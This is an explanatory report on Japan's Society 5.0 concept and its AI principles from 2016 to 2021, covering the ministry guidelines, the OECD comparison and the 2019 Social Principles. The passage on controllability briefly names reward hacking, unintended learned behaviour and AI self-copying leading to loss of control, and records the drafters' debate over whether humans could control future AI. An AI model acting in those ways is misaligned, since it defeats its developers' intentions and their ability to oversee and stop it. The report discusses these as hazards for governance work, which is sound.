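# Society 5.0 and human-centric AI policy in Japan, 2016 to 2021

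## What was Society 5.0, and when did it become "human-centred"?

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the society it aims to build after the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. There, linked data systems would supply each person with the goods and services they need. The name entered national policy on 22 January 2016, when the Cabinet adopted the Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016). Over the next five years, officials and expert committees wrote guidelines, principles and strategies for artificial intelligence (AI), and the phrase "human-centric" or "human-centred" became the label for that work. The Cabinet Office now traces the phrase to the 2016 Plan, although the Plan does not contain it.

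### The Plan and the council behind it

A Basic Plan is Japan's five-year national plan for science and technology, written with a view about ten years ahead. The Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995 set up the system, and the first plan followed in 1996. According to *The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary* (Harayama and Takegami, 2016), the Fifth took effect on 1 April 2016 and has four pillars: creating future industries and changing society, meeting economic and social challenges, strengthening the research base, and moving people, knowledge and money more freely between universities and companies. Society 5.0 belongs to the first pillar. The stress on society was fairly new. When the Cabinet Office later ran word-analysis software over all five plans, "society" ranked third among the words most characteristic of the Fifth but was not in the top ten for the Third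 or the Fourth.

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a body in the Cabinet Office, prepares the plans. It dates from 2001 and took its present name in 2014. The prime minister chairs it, and the other members are ministers, including the communications minister, and outside experts appointed by the prime minister with the consent of both houses of parliament. Kyuma (2017) described the council in *我が国の科学技術イノベーション戦略* ("Japan's Strategy for Science, Technology and Innovation"), writing as one of its full-time expert members. It advises on basic policy and on how to divide budgets and staff, evaluates large national research projects, and can give the prime minister its opinion without being asked. In Kyuma's account, it ranks one level above the ministries.

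The Plan gives CSTI fairly soft tools. Each year the council writes a Comprehensive Strategy identifying the policies that need most attention, and it tracks indicators and uses the results to inform guidance on science budgets. The Plan sets spending targets but no penalties for missing them. The Government of Japan aimed for public and private research spending of at least 4% of GDP, with 1% from the government, or about 26 trillion yen of public money over five years, assuming nominal growth of 3.3% a year. The government acknowledged in the Plan that it had missed its investment targets ever since the Second Plan. By mid-2017 CSTI put the gap at 0.9 trillion yen a year, the difference between the initial science budget of 3.5 trillion yen and the 4.4 trillion implied by the 2020 goal.

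The Plan was meant to solve social problems and improve Japan's standing in research. The population was ageing, the birth rate was low, rural economies were declining, and social security costs were rising. Japan was slipping in international rankings for both the quantity and quality of its research papers, and able students were hesitating to start doctorates. Public trust in scientists had also fallen after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident and after recent cases of research fraud.

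Japan was also responding to foreign competition. Germany had its Industry 4.0 programme, the United States its Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and China its Made in China 2025, all of which used information technology to modernise factories. Japan's plan was to apply the same technology well beyond factories, to transport, health, finance and public services, where an ageing country would need it most. The drafters also thought that if Japan solved the problems of an ageing society first, it could sell the solutions abroad as packaged systems.

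### How the super-smart society would work

"Super-smart society" is the Plan's description of the goal. People would get the goods and services they need, when they need them and in the right amount, whatever their age, sex, region or language. The mechanism is a loop between the physical world and "cyberspace", meaning the networks and computers where data are stored and processed. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0とは* ("What Is Society 5.0?"), a set of explanatory slides, shows it in three steps:

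1. Sensors collect data in the physical world about the environment, the working of machines, and people.
2. The data accumulate in cyberspace, where AI analyses them.
3. The results go back to the physical world as information, as suggestions, or as direct instructions to machines.

The slides contrast this with the information society, where people had to find and analyse information themselves. In Society 5.0, machines would analyse it for them and might act on the results without being asked.

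A single loop of this kind is automation, but the Government of Japan wanted to join many loops so that data from one field could improve services in another. It accepted that nobody could build this all at once, so it started with 11 systems that the 2015 Comprehensive Strategy had already identified. Three were "core" systems, chosen because they would help industry compete and speed up links with the rest: intelligent transport, the energy value chain (from production to use), and new manufacturing systems. The other eight covered community care, the food chain, farm production, hospitality for visitors, infrastructure upkeep, resilience to natural disasters, development of new materials, and global environmental data.

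The government planned to build a common platform beneath these systems in stages. Much of it would consist of standard interfaces and data formats, so that one system could read another's data, along with shared security technology and a function for managing risk. All the systems would use national data sources: three-dimensional maps, satellite positioning, weather data, and the public system for verifying identity online. The Plan also called for ways to measure the platform's economic and social effects, including its costs.

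*成長戦略による変革後の生活・現場 (Society 5.0)* (2017), a set of government slides on daily life after the growth strategy has taken effect, gives an example from transport. An older person whose district has lost its railway and bus routes drives to the go club, the shops and the clinic, and their worried family wants them to stop. The slides' solution is an automated bus on the prefectural road, with a connecting service from a roadside station.

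In the loop, sensors would record where the bus is and what is around it, and satellite positioning would place it on a three-dimensional map. Software would work out a safe speed and path, and the steering and brakes would follow them. These steps need only the transport system. The common platform would matter if the bus service also used, say, a clinic's appointment data to decide when to send a vehicle. The Plan named community care among the systems to link with the core three as soon as possible.

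The same slides describe an elderly father who sees his doctor remotely and now travels to the clinic once a month instead of once a week, and a mother whose condition improves under a care plan drawn up with data and AI. The households are invented, so they are good evidence of what the government wanted but not of whether any of it worked.

### The place of AI, ethics and security

AI plays only a small part in the 2016 text on Society 5.0. The Government of Japan listed 14 technologies to strengthen. Seven were for the platform: cybersecurity, the architecture of connected devices, big data analytics, AI, computing devices, networks, and edge computing (processing data close to where sensors collect them). The other seven were fields in which Japan considered itself strong, such as robotics, sensors, actuators (the parts that turn a computed result into movement) and new materials. The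 single line on AI describes it as support for connected devices, data analytics and advanced communication. Drawing knowledge out of data is listed separately, under big data analytics, but the Cabinet Office's explanatory slides present it as a function of AI.

The Plan is also general about ethics. It names AI, along with genetic testing and regenerative medicine, as a field where society as a whole has to decide contentious ethical or legal questions. The government was to hold discussions with the people affected and fund research on ethical, legal and social issues that included the humanities and social sciences. It was then to forecast benefits, costs and unintended uses, and design a framework that balanced them. The government and academic societies were to work on ethical guidelines "as and when necessary". The drafters saw open legal questions about personal data and the liability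 of manufacturers and service providers. They were at least as worried that old rules would hold back new services, and they proposed deregulation and special zones for trials.

The drafters were firmer about security. Once networks control buses and power grids, a cyberattack can do physical harm, so designers were to build protection into each system from the planning stage. Even here the drafters were also thinking of the market, and called security a source of industrial value and competitiveness. None of these passages gives AI developers a specific duty.

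AI quickly gained importance after that. CSTI's *諮問第15号「科学技術イノベーション総合戦略2017について」に対する答申* (2017), the council's text of the Comprehensive Strategy for 2017, groups AI, data analytics and connected devices as "AI-related technology" and calls them the key to Society 5.0. It sets three priority fields for AI (productivity, health and care, and mobility), with information security common to all three. It also acknowledges that machines may take over work people do now and that workers will need retraining. It makes larger promises than before, claiming that a shrinking population would no longer be a threat in Society 5.0, but the passage offers no estimate to support that.

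### Where "human-centred" came from

The government's AI Strategy of 2019 traces the phrase "human-centric society" to the 2017 Strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page, however, states that the Fifth Plan first proposed Society 5.0 as "a human-centered society", and it puts those words in quotation marks. The two accounts cannot both be right, and the documents themselves mostly resolve the conflict.

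Five weeks before the Cabinet decision, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) defined the super-smart society entirely by how well services match needs. The Cabinet kept the substance of that definition in January 2016. The English translation of the Plan does not use "human-centred" in any spelling. The two opening chapters of the Japanese government's original text, *科学技術基本計画* (2016), set out the vision, and they do not use the Japanese equivalent, 人間中心, either. The closest wording there is a passing reference to people as the main actors of society, which the official translation weakens to "the people who make up society". The idea was therefore faintly present in January 2016, but the phrase came later.

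The new definition soon appeared in full in CSTI's *「地域における人とくらしのワーキンググループ」について* (2016), slides dated 7 December 2016 for a working group on people and daily life in the regions. The slides define Society 5.0 as a new kind of economy and society that merges cyberspace with physical space. It supplies goods and services without gaps between regions, ages, sexes or languages, and so both achieves economic growth and solves social problems. People in it live comfortable, lively, high-quality lives, and it is "a human-centred society". Seven weeks later, Harayama (2017), in *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* ("Japan's Future Society as Seen in 'Society 5.0'"), presented the concept with people "at the core" and everyone taking part. Yuko Harayama was a full-time member of CSTI, so this was close to the council's own view.

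The Comprehensive Strategy of June 2017 repeats the December definition almost word for word. The AI Strategy therefore credits a document that does contain the phrase, but CSTI had already been using it for at least six months. The safest conclusion is that the wording entered official use between late January and early December 2016.

The meaning of "Society 5.0" changed in the same period. In the Japanese text of the Plan, it is the name of a set of initiatives intended to produce a "super-smart society". By December 2016, it meant the society itself. The older term then became less prominent. "Super-smart society" still follows "Society 5.0" in brackets in the chapter headings of the Cabinet Office's *科学技術イノベーション総合戦略２０１６* (2016), the Comprehensive Strategy of May 2016, but it does not appear in the 2017 headings.

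The 2017 Strategy probably helped cause the mistaken belief that the Fifth Plan defined Society 5.0 as human-centred. Its definition first describes Society 5.0 as the future society put forward in the Fifth Plan, then calls it human-centred. A hurried reader could easily take the whole sentence for a summary of the Plan, as later officials did. The Cabinet Office's *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿* ("The Society 5.0 to Aim For"), a paper for the drafting of the Sixth Plan, states that the Fifth Plan "defined" Society 5.0 this way. The website's wording is a little more careful lower down, where it credits the definition to the Fifth Plan "etc.", which could include the yearly strategies.

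The version that the paper and the website attribute to the Plan is also shorter than the one CSTI wrote in 2016. It keeps the merging of cyberspace and physical space, economic growth, the solving of social problems, and the human-centred society. It leaves out the promise to close gaps between regions, ages, sexes and languages, which was the most concrete part and the one that does come from the Plan. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the drafting paper also acknowledges that ordinary people find Society 5.0 hard to picture, and that few can explain how it differs from the information society. The Sixth Plan defined Society 5.0 again in 2021.

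The mistake matters because it makes "human-centred" look like a founding principle from which Japan's AI policy followed. In 2016 and 2017 the phrase came at the end of a definition about well-matched services and only described how people would live once they had those services. The definition did not address who should control an AI system or who should answer for the harm it does. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was already discussing those questions and running its own expert studies of AI.

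## What did the communications ministry ask of AI developers, and did other countries follow?

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) began studying advanced networks and AI in early 2015, about a year before the Cabinet adopted the Fifth Basic Plan. By July 2017 its experts had drafted nine voluntary principles for AI developers. The G7 countries agreed to discuss the idea. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues many non-binding policy standards, adopted its own AI principles. Japan clearly helped to start the international discussion, but the evidence that it shaped the wording of the OECD principles is much weaker.

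### From a study group to the Conference

In *Draft Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Guidelines for International Discussions* (2018), the law professor Souichirou Kozuka describes how the work grew. The first study group reported in June 2015. Its 12 members were engineers, economists and some people from industry, with no lawyers. Its successor had 47 members, a few of them lawyers, and met from February to June 2016. In October 2016 the communications ministry (MIC) formed the Conference toward AI Network Society, with 34 members and four advisers. One subgroup worked on principles for developers and another on the likely effects of AI.

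The Conference was fairly informal. Japanese ministries usually take important policies to councils established by law, or to study groups run by one of their own sections. MIC's policy research institute ran the Conference, which probably helped its members discuss subjects outside the ministry's jurisdiction, such as self-driving cars and medicine. Other ministries continued their own work in those fields. For instance, a transport ministry group concluded in March 2018 that the law on liability for car accidents needed some changes for self-driving cars but no radical restructuring.

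The Conference called its own vision of the future the "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会). People would live in harmony with networks of AI systems and exchange data, information and knowledge freely and safely, so that they could work together across distance in every field. "Wisdom" means the human ability to deal with things by applying intelligence to what is known. The experts' 2016 report took this goal to imply that people, not AI systems, should be at the centre of society and in command of the technology. MIC reproduced that passage in *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), a set of papers for its first public consultation. The papers also include a December 2016 proposal by the Conference's secretariat that the guidelines should serve a "human-centred" Wisdom Network Society. "Human-centred" had more content here than in CSTI's definition of Society 5.0 from the same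 month, because it was partly about whether people or AI systems were in charge.

Japan had two official visions of the future, MIC's Wisdom Network Society and CSTI's Society 5.0. Society 5.0 had the backing of the whole Cabinet, and Kozuka thought the two might conflict, with MIC having to fit its work into CSTI's concept. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office set up its own group to write AI principles, which used MIC's guidelines as material for discussion. Kozuka expected the group to produce similar rules but was unsure whether the Wisdom Network Society would survive.

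An expert who sat on the government's committees told Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, that the term "AI network society" came out of a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should own AI. According to the expert, AI would belong to the economy ministry as an industry and to the science ministry as a technology, so MIC stressed the network. Another of Wright's three interviewees traced the term to a Japanese way of thinking that does not separate subject from object. The bureaucratic explanation seems more likely, because Kozuka found no trace of Japanese culture in the guidelines themselves.

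### From eight principles to nine

In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, took the idea of guidelines for AI research and development to a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. Japan handed out a one-page document from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It listed eight principles, each one sentence long, and cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models. According to *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides by a ministry official, Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead international discussions towards a non-binding framework, and the other countries agreed. Agreeing to hold discussions did not amount to endorsing the eight principles.

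The Conference published its nine principles on 28 July 2017, as MIC announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The table paraphrases both versions. The text of the nine comes from *AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies.

| Principle | April 2016 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | None | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together |
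| Transparency | Ensure the ability to explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to verifying inputs and outputs and explaining judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Safety | Consider danger to people's lives and bodies | Consider harm to life, body or property through moving parts or other devices |
| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
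| Privacy | Consider the privacy of users and third parties | The same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| User assistance | Consider how the system can help users and give them choices | The same in substance |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to be accountable to them |

The change of verbs between 2016 and 2017 matters more than the addition of collaboration. In 2016 developers were to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, but in 2017 they only had to "pay attention" to them. The words "by humans" were also removed from the principle on control.

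The secretariat proposed a principle of collaboration to stress the benefits of linking AI systems. It considered opening the list with transparency and controllability, the problems most specific to AI, but preferred to put collaboration first, partly because anyone quoting the first two or three principles would then mention a benefit as well as risks. The Conference's vice-chair had warned that too much talk of risk would leave an unhappy impression. When a member of the public later asked for ethics to come first, the ministry replied that the order did not rank the values, though the drafters had considered the message it would send.

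### What developers should do

The guidelines cover software that changes its own outputs or program as it learns in use, and systems containing such software, if they can connect to a network. They exclude development in closed laboratories and secure test environments. A company that builds on another firm's AI system counts as a user in relation to that firm and as a developer in relation to its own customers.

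Under the transparency principle, developers should make it possible to check a system's inputs and outputs and to explain its judgments. Kozuka notes that this is hardest for systems that keep learning after release. If such a system causes harm, harmless original code does not excuse the developer, who should have made it possible to find out afterwards how the system learned. In December 2016 the secretariat had suggested a firmer rule for AI that could endanger life or make important decisions about individuals. Developers would have to ensure that others could check its inputs, outputs and communications. They would only have to make reasonable efforts to do the same for its internal reasoning, because deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) produces judgments that are hard to trace. The final comments apply a standard of reasonableness to the whole principle, depending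 on the technology and its use.

For controllability, the ministry asked developers to test a system before release, both to verify that it is formally consistent and to validate that it does what it is meant to do. It also asked them to consider supervision by humans or other trusted AI systems, and ways to stop, disconnect or repair the system. In its replies to a second consultation, the ministry listed specific failures the drafters had in mind. These included "reward hacking", where a system formally achieves its goal but acts against its developer's intention. The ministry also listed unintended behaviour that a system learns in use, and loss of control after an AI system copies itself.

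Safety is about physical harm. Kozuka explains two methods from the comments. "Intrinsic safety" reduces the source of danger, for example by limiting the kinetic energy of a robot's moving parts. "Functional safety" adds a device to control the danger, such as automatic braking. A slow, light delivery robot would be an example of the first, and a heavy one that stops for a child would be an example of the second. Developers should also explain how a design ranks life, body and property when it cannot protect them all. This matters most for self-driving cars, whose designers may have to decide in advance whom to protect in a crash.

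The other principles cover more familiar ground:

- Collaboration means following international standards, opening interfaces, and licensing essential patents fairly. Developers should also watch for new risks when their system meets somebody else's.
- Security adds reliability and resistance to physical attack to the usual protection of information.
- Privacy covers personal data, the peace of private life and the secrecy of communications. Developers should assess the effects on it in advance.
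- Under ethics, they should take measures against unfair discrimination that comes from prejudice in training data, and respect international human rights and humanitarian law.
- User assistance means clear interfaces, timely choices, and designs that older and disabled people can use.
- Accountability means giving users information about the system and involving the people it affects.

### Could humans control future AI?

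One of the drafters told Wright that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars said that humans must. The group settled on abstract wording and soft law (published norms that carry no legal penalty) so that both sides could agree.

The remarks the secretariat recorded in late 2016 are milder, though they are only a selection. A member named Hori wanted developers to do whatever they could to keep systems from getting out of control, and thought some AI systems might have to control others. Kuze doubted that anyone could guarantee control but insisted that something had to be done. Kurihara pointed out that a swarm of AI systems may behave very differently from any one of them, and suggested testing them in an enclosed "AI ranch". Hirano worried about accidents that no designer could foresee and that nobody might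 be responsible for.

A public comment then argued that the principle was unrealistic, because it was not clear that anyone could stop an AI system safely, and that a better one would help society accept the remaining risk. The ministry kept the principle but replied that it was not a standard to meet. It asked developers to pay attention to control as far as their technology allowed, and to account for what they had done, including the limits of their control. A developer whose system nobody could reliably stop might still follow the principle by admitting as much. This made agreement possible, but it left the lawyers' "must" with little force.

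### Why the guidelines bind nobody

Kozuka calls the approach "state-induced self-regulation", in which the government organises the drafting of rules and industry follows them voluntarily. Kozuka finds no explicit reason in the guidelines for avoiding law, but they mention how fast AI is developing, and the usual fear is that early regulation will stifle a new technology. The secretariat had made that case for one area, the rules for connecting AI systems, arguing that AI was in its infancy and that it was too early to consider legislation until harm became clearly likely. The intended readership probably mattered too, because the secretariat planned the guidelines as a possible annex to an OECD Council recommendation, and such recommendations are not legally binding.

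Liability was not missing from the start. In December 2016 the secretariat floated a scheme with three parts:

1. A developer could volunteer information about its AI to an independent body, which would certify that the AI met the principles.
2. If certified AI then harmed a third party, the user who had trusted the certificate would have reduced legal liability, or none.
3. To avoid leaving the victim with nobody to sue, the service provider or the developer would take on a corresponding share, possibly with insurance.

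The secretariat also suggested taking the principles into account in public procurement and research grants. These ideas were for governments to consider and would have gone in the recommendation accompanying the principles. MIC deleted the certification proposal after the consultation, and Kozuka found neither liability rules nor any mention of enforcement in the finished guidelines.

Kozuka suggests that rules the government did not mean to enforce offer developers a kind of safe harbour. Following them might not exempt a company from liability, but it would help to show that the company had no bad motive. Kozuka also warns against concluding that a developer who has explained how a system works has passed all the risk to the user. Accountability can mean answering for results, whatever the developer explained beforehand.

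### What the objectors changed

MIC consulted the public from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, and again from 14 June to 7 July, according to the notice for the second round. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, submitted objections on the last day of the first round. JANE wanted a free and open environment for innovation, and asked how AI differed from ordinary computing. It argued that privacy problems were better handled when people use AI than when developers build it. It also feared that third-party certification and pressure on developers to provide information would discourage development.

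Business got much of what it asked for, though the privacy principle stayed. The ministry's replies show that it added the definition of AI, which it had at first avoided because researchers do not agree on one. It also exempted secure test environments on shared networks as well as physical laboratories, added the "reasonable" limit to transparency, and removed certification so that nobody would mistake it for a compulsory official scheme. The replies do not name the commenters, so the changes that match JANE's requests cannot be attributed to JANE alone.

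MIC refused to narrow the scope. In the first round, it rejected a request to cover only AI that does not act autonomously. In the second, critics asked it to leave out general AI, meaning systems with broad abilities instead of one specialised task. They argued that such AI was far off and that including it could restrict research. The ministry answered that experts disagreed about when general AI would arrive, that no sharp line separated it from specialised AI, and that it might bring wider risks, which already worried people. It added only a promise to keep the definition under discussion. Another commenter wanted outright bans on giving AI weapons or the ability to copy itself. MIC pointed to the existing comments on humanitarian law and control, and added no bans.

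The companion AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 address the people and companies that use AI, because a system that learns can change after its developer has finished with it. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) set out ten principles, including proper use, data quality and fairness. It also raised the question of when a human should decide whether to accept an AI system's judgment, for example when a doctor uses diagnostic AI. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, objected in *AI ガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見* (2019) that companies might feel they had to satisfy every item, and asked MIC to call the document a study of issues instead of guidelines. MIC kept the name, and its replies to comments on that year's report, *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, pointed to a footnote stating that nobody should apply the text to the letter like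 a statute. The Conference's *Report 2020* (2020) describes both sets of guidelines as a reference for companies writing their own principles.

### Did the OECD and the G20 follow Japan?

The international discussion that MIC had sought took place. In September 2017 the G7 ministers met in Turin and declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI. According to an annex that Tsuchiya quotes, the Takamatsu meeting started the debate, and the Japanese guidelines were an example of the exchanges that followed. On 26 and 27 October the OECD and MIC held a conference on AI policy in Paris, where two members of the Conference presented the draft. The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles modelled on it in June, under Japan's presidency.

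Japanese officials and experts claim more than that. All three of Wright's interviewees believed that Japan's documents had helped set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD's principles in particular. In March 2024, MIC and the economy ministry still described Japan as having led the debate ahead of the rest of the world. They did so in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024), slides on a plan to merge the two sets of guidelines with a later set for business.

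The texts support this only in part. The OECD's entry on the Japanese guidelines lists the OECD principles they address. Transparency and accountability appear in both sets, safety and security share one OECD heading with robustness, and dignity and autonomy fit under "human-centred values and fairness". However, controllability, user assistance and collaboration have no OECD heading of their own, although the Conference had put collaboration first on its list. The overlap is greatest among ideas that were already common, though comparing headings is a coarse test because the same ideas could appear in the text beneath them.

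An OECD drafter who had never seen the Japanese text could still have taken transparency or accountability from the same sources the Conference used. A member of the Conference told Wright that the group had combined existing principles from abroad, including those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Future of Life Institute, both based in the United States. The secretariat's paper of December 2016 cites both, along with reports from the White House and the British House of Commons.

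Claims that Japan influenced the OECD's principles rest on the recollections of people who worked on the Japanese texts and on the order of the meetings, not on drafting records. Such records could settle the question if they showed the OECD's experts adopting a Japanese proposal. The G20 principles add no independent evidence about wording, because they follow the OECD's. The Turin annex is the best evidence of Japan's influence, since other governments signed it, but it credits Japan only with starting a debate.

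## What do the 2019 Social Principles say, and who shaped them?

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* are the nearest thing Japan had to a national statement on AI ethics. A council of ministers adopted them on 29 March 2019, about two months before the OECD adopted its own AI principles. The drafters addressed the seven principles mainly to legislators and public bodies, and asked companies to write their own rules. Business people were the largest group on the drafting council, but the council rejected several changes that industry requested. The final principles provide no remedy for people harmed by AI systems.

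### From an advisory report to a government position

The Cabinet Office began with an advisory board on AI and human society, which met six times between May 2016 and January 2017. The board sorted the issues into ethical, legal, economic, educational, social and research questions. It was concerned that AI might rank people, or manipulate their feelings, beliefs or conduct without their knowledge. It also asked who would be responsible for accidents, and whether people who could not use AI would fall behind. Its report was mostly an agenda for ministries and the OECD.

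A review council took over in 2018. According to the minutes of its first session, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), its task was to write principles that Japan could take to the G7 and the OECD. It was to draw on the communications ministry's guidelines for developers, the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and ongoing work at the business federation Keidanren. The council held its eighth and last session on 13 December 2018, and the Cabinet Office invited public comments on the draft from 15 January to 14 February 2019.

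The day after the comments closed, the government re-established the council under a slightly different name. It now reported to a body of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, because officials wanted the principles to be the position of the whole government. The new council went through the comments on 28 February and left the remaining wording to its chair and vice-chair.

In *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, M. Maruyama (2023; not Hiroshi Maruyama, who sat on the council) applied quantitative text analysis to the minutes of the eight sessions of 2018. The study traces how the principles developed through the topics raised in each session. This method is better for showing what members discussed than whose view prevailed. The study also stops before the meeting of 28 February, where members accepted or rejected particular changes, so the minutes of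 that meeting are better evidence of influence.

### Who sat on the council

Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the council and the communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and led Keidanren's task force on the use of AI. The table sorts all 25 members by main affiliation, so Kazuto Ataka, who also taught at Keio University, appears under Yahoo Japan.

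| Affiliation | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 | Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Yahoo Japan, NTT Data, Sompo Japan Nipponkoa, Araya, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, manma, Preferred Networks, Dwango |
| Universities | 6 | Tokyo (four members), Keio, Chuo |
| Public research institutes | 4 | Institutes for communications, industrial science, general science (RIKEN) and statistics |
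| Associations | 3 | Japan Medical Association, Japan Deep Learning Association, a study group on technology for older people |
| Law firms | 1 | Nishimura & Asahi |

No trade union, consumer organisation or human rights group had a seat. The study group on technology for older people probably came closest to representing ordinary users.

Much of the first session was about competition with the United States and China. Kitano compared Japan to a football team losing 5–0 away from home, and argued that ethical principles would be useless if Japanese companies ended up on American or Chinese platforms and had to follow their owners' rules. Yutaka Matsuo of the Japan Deep Learning Association agreed that nothing would matter unless Japan won in industry. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, disagreed. He thought the council had little need to discuss whether Japan was winning,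 since it meant to propose the principles to the world.

### Three values and an "AI-Ready Society"

The principles rest on three values:

- Dignity means that people use AI as a tool to extend their abilities. They should not depend on it too heavily, and nobody should use it to control them.
- Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds can each pursue their own idea of well-being.
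- Sustainability covers the environment and social inequality, but also a steady supply of new businesses.

The council then described the "AI-Ready Society", a society that has changed its education, industry and institutions to benefit from AI. Individuals would know enough about AI to use it at work and at home, companies would build their strategies around it, and all kinds of information would be in a form AI could analyse. Public systems such as health care and transport would adapt as the technology developed. People would also learn to recognise bias in data caused by statistical error, existing social conditions and malicious users.

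The term probably came from business. Kitano told the first session that Keidanren's task force was already working towards an "AI-Ready Japan", and Ataka, who was involved in that work, suggested offering other countries an AI-ready planet. Wright objects that the idea makes society adapt to AI, when AI should adapt to society. That describes much of the chapter fairly, but the council also insisted that humans must decide what AI is for, and wanted people who struggle to make themselves heard to have a say in how society governs it.

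### What counts as AI

The Cabinet Office text treats AI as "highly complex information systems in general". The council said it used this description because researchers do not agree on a definition of AI and companies usually build AI into larger systems instead of using it alone.

Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep learning company, had raised the problem the day before the first session. It told the council that people used "AI" for three different things:

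1. Hypothetical general AI, which could solve unfamiliar problems creatively. Nobody yet knew how to build it, and the company warned that arguments based on fiction could distract from realistic risks.
2. Information systems in general. The communications ministry's definition, software that changes its outputs as it learns in use, already covered a Japanese typing program that reorders its suggestions.
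3. Systems built with statistical machine learning, including deep learning. Here the company wanted experts who understood the technique to lead the discussion.

The company asked the council to specify which meaning of "AI" it intended, because the risks, the benefits and the best strategy for Japan differed for each. If the council meant information systems in general, the company said, it should drop the word "AI" and write principles for information systems. The council chose that broader meaning but kept the word.

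Preferred Networks still had some influence on the breadth of the definition. Hiroshi Maruyama, who drafted the company's opinion, was a council member. In the minutes of 28 February, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN recalled that an earlier version had focused on systems that learn from data about their surroundings. He remembered Maruyama objecting that this would leave out programs that learn by playing against themselves, as some Go programs do. Five commenters, including Fujitsu and the Japanese Bankers Association, found the definition too broad. The council kept the definition and added a longer justification.

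A broad definition prevents a company from escaping the principles by arguing that its product is not AI. It also makes the principles less precise, because the same sentences have to cover both a payroll database and a self-driving car.

### The seven principles

- **Human-centric.** AI must not infringe rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. People decide how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the results according to the nature of the problem.
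- **Education and literacy.** Everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age. Policymakers and managers need an accurate understanding of AI, and developers need some social science and ethics.
- **Privacy.** AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from their behaviour. Systems that use personal data should therefore have ways to ensure accuracy and to give people a real part in managing their data, with more protection for more sensitive data.
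- **Security.** Society should study and manage the new risks, and should not rely on a single AI system or a few.
- **Fair competition.** No country or company should use a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly, and wealth and influence should not become unfairly concentrated.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency.** AI should not lead to unjustified discrimination. People should get suitable explanations of when an AI system is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what ensures that its results are appropriate.
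- **Innovation.** Universities, companies and government should work together across borders, share data and computing power, and develop "AI engineering", meaning reliable methods for building, testing and running these systems.

The secretariat compared the draft with the European Union's draft ethics guidelines and found no European counterpart to the principles of fair competition or innovation. It suggested presenting these two as Japan's original contribution.

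The innovation principle also contains one of the firmest instructions to the government, which "must proceed with regulatory reforms" wherever rules impede AI. The council did not name these rules or give a test for telling an obstacle from a safeguard. The Japanese text uses the same strong form for regulatory reform and for giving explanations, but the English version uses "must" for reform and "should" for explanations, so its readers might conclude that only reform is compulsory.

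The Social Principles have a separate heading for developers and businesses but almost no content under it. The council asked them to set and follow their own principles, based on the three values and the seven social principles. It also hoped for an international consensus in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company buys software that scores job applications and trains it on records of its past hires, most of whom were men. The software learns to give women lower scores, and a qualified woman applies and gets rejected.

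The fairness principle rules out discrimination by gender, and the applicant should learn that an AI system scored her, what data it used and how the company checked its results. If the software guessed at her political views from her online activity, the privacy principle would apply too. Under the human-centric principle, the employer must decide how to use the tool and shares responsibility with the software's developer, but the principle doesn't specify what each is responsible for. Under the education principle, the managers should have known that data from past hiring could be biased. If most large employers used the same product, the security principle would arguably apply as well, because one flaw could shut her out of much of the job market.

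The principles give her no right to have a person review the decision, no body to complain to, and no compensation. She would have to find a remedy in some other law. On 28 February the secretariat pointed out that the European draft gave examples of redress, from money to an apology, and suggested that Japan could learn from them, but the final text contains nothing similar.

At the same meeting, Nakagawa observed that employers were increasingly using AI in recruitment and wanted to add the word "management" to the governance section, partly to cover this. The other members thought the word did not belong there, and it stayed out. That autumn, a Japanese magazine on personnel management reported that debate on rules for AI in this field had not yet begun in earnest.

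### What the comments changed

The Cabinet Office received 115 comments, 92 of them from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. The secretariat's table of comments and proposed replies lists requests from BSA, an international trade group for software companies, and from JEITA, which represents Japan's electronics industry. The secretariat was often willing to accept requests, but its proposals were not final. The table here tracks what happened to six requests between the January draft and the final Japanese text.

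| Request | Secretariat's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| BSA: state that not all AI increases privacy risks | Add it | Added |
| BSA: soften the claim that AI cannot always cope with rare events and attacks | Soften it | Draft wording kept |
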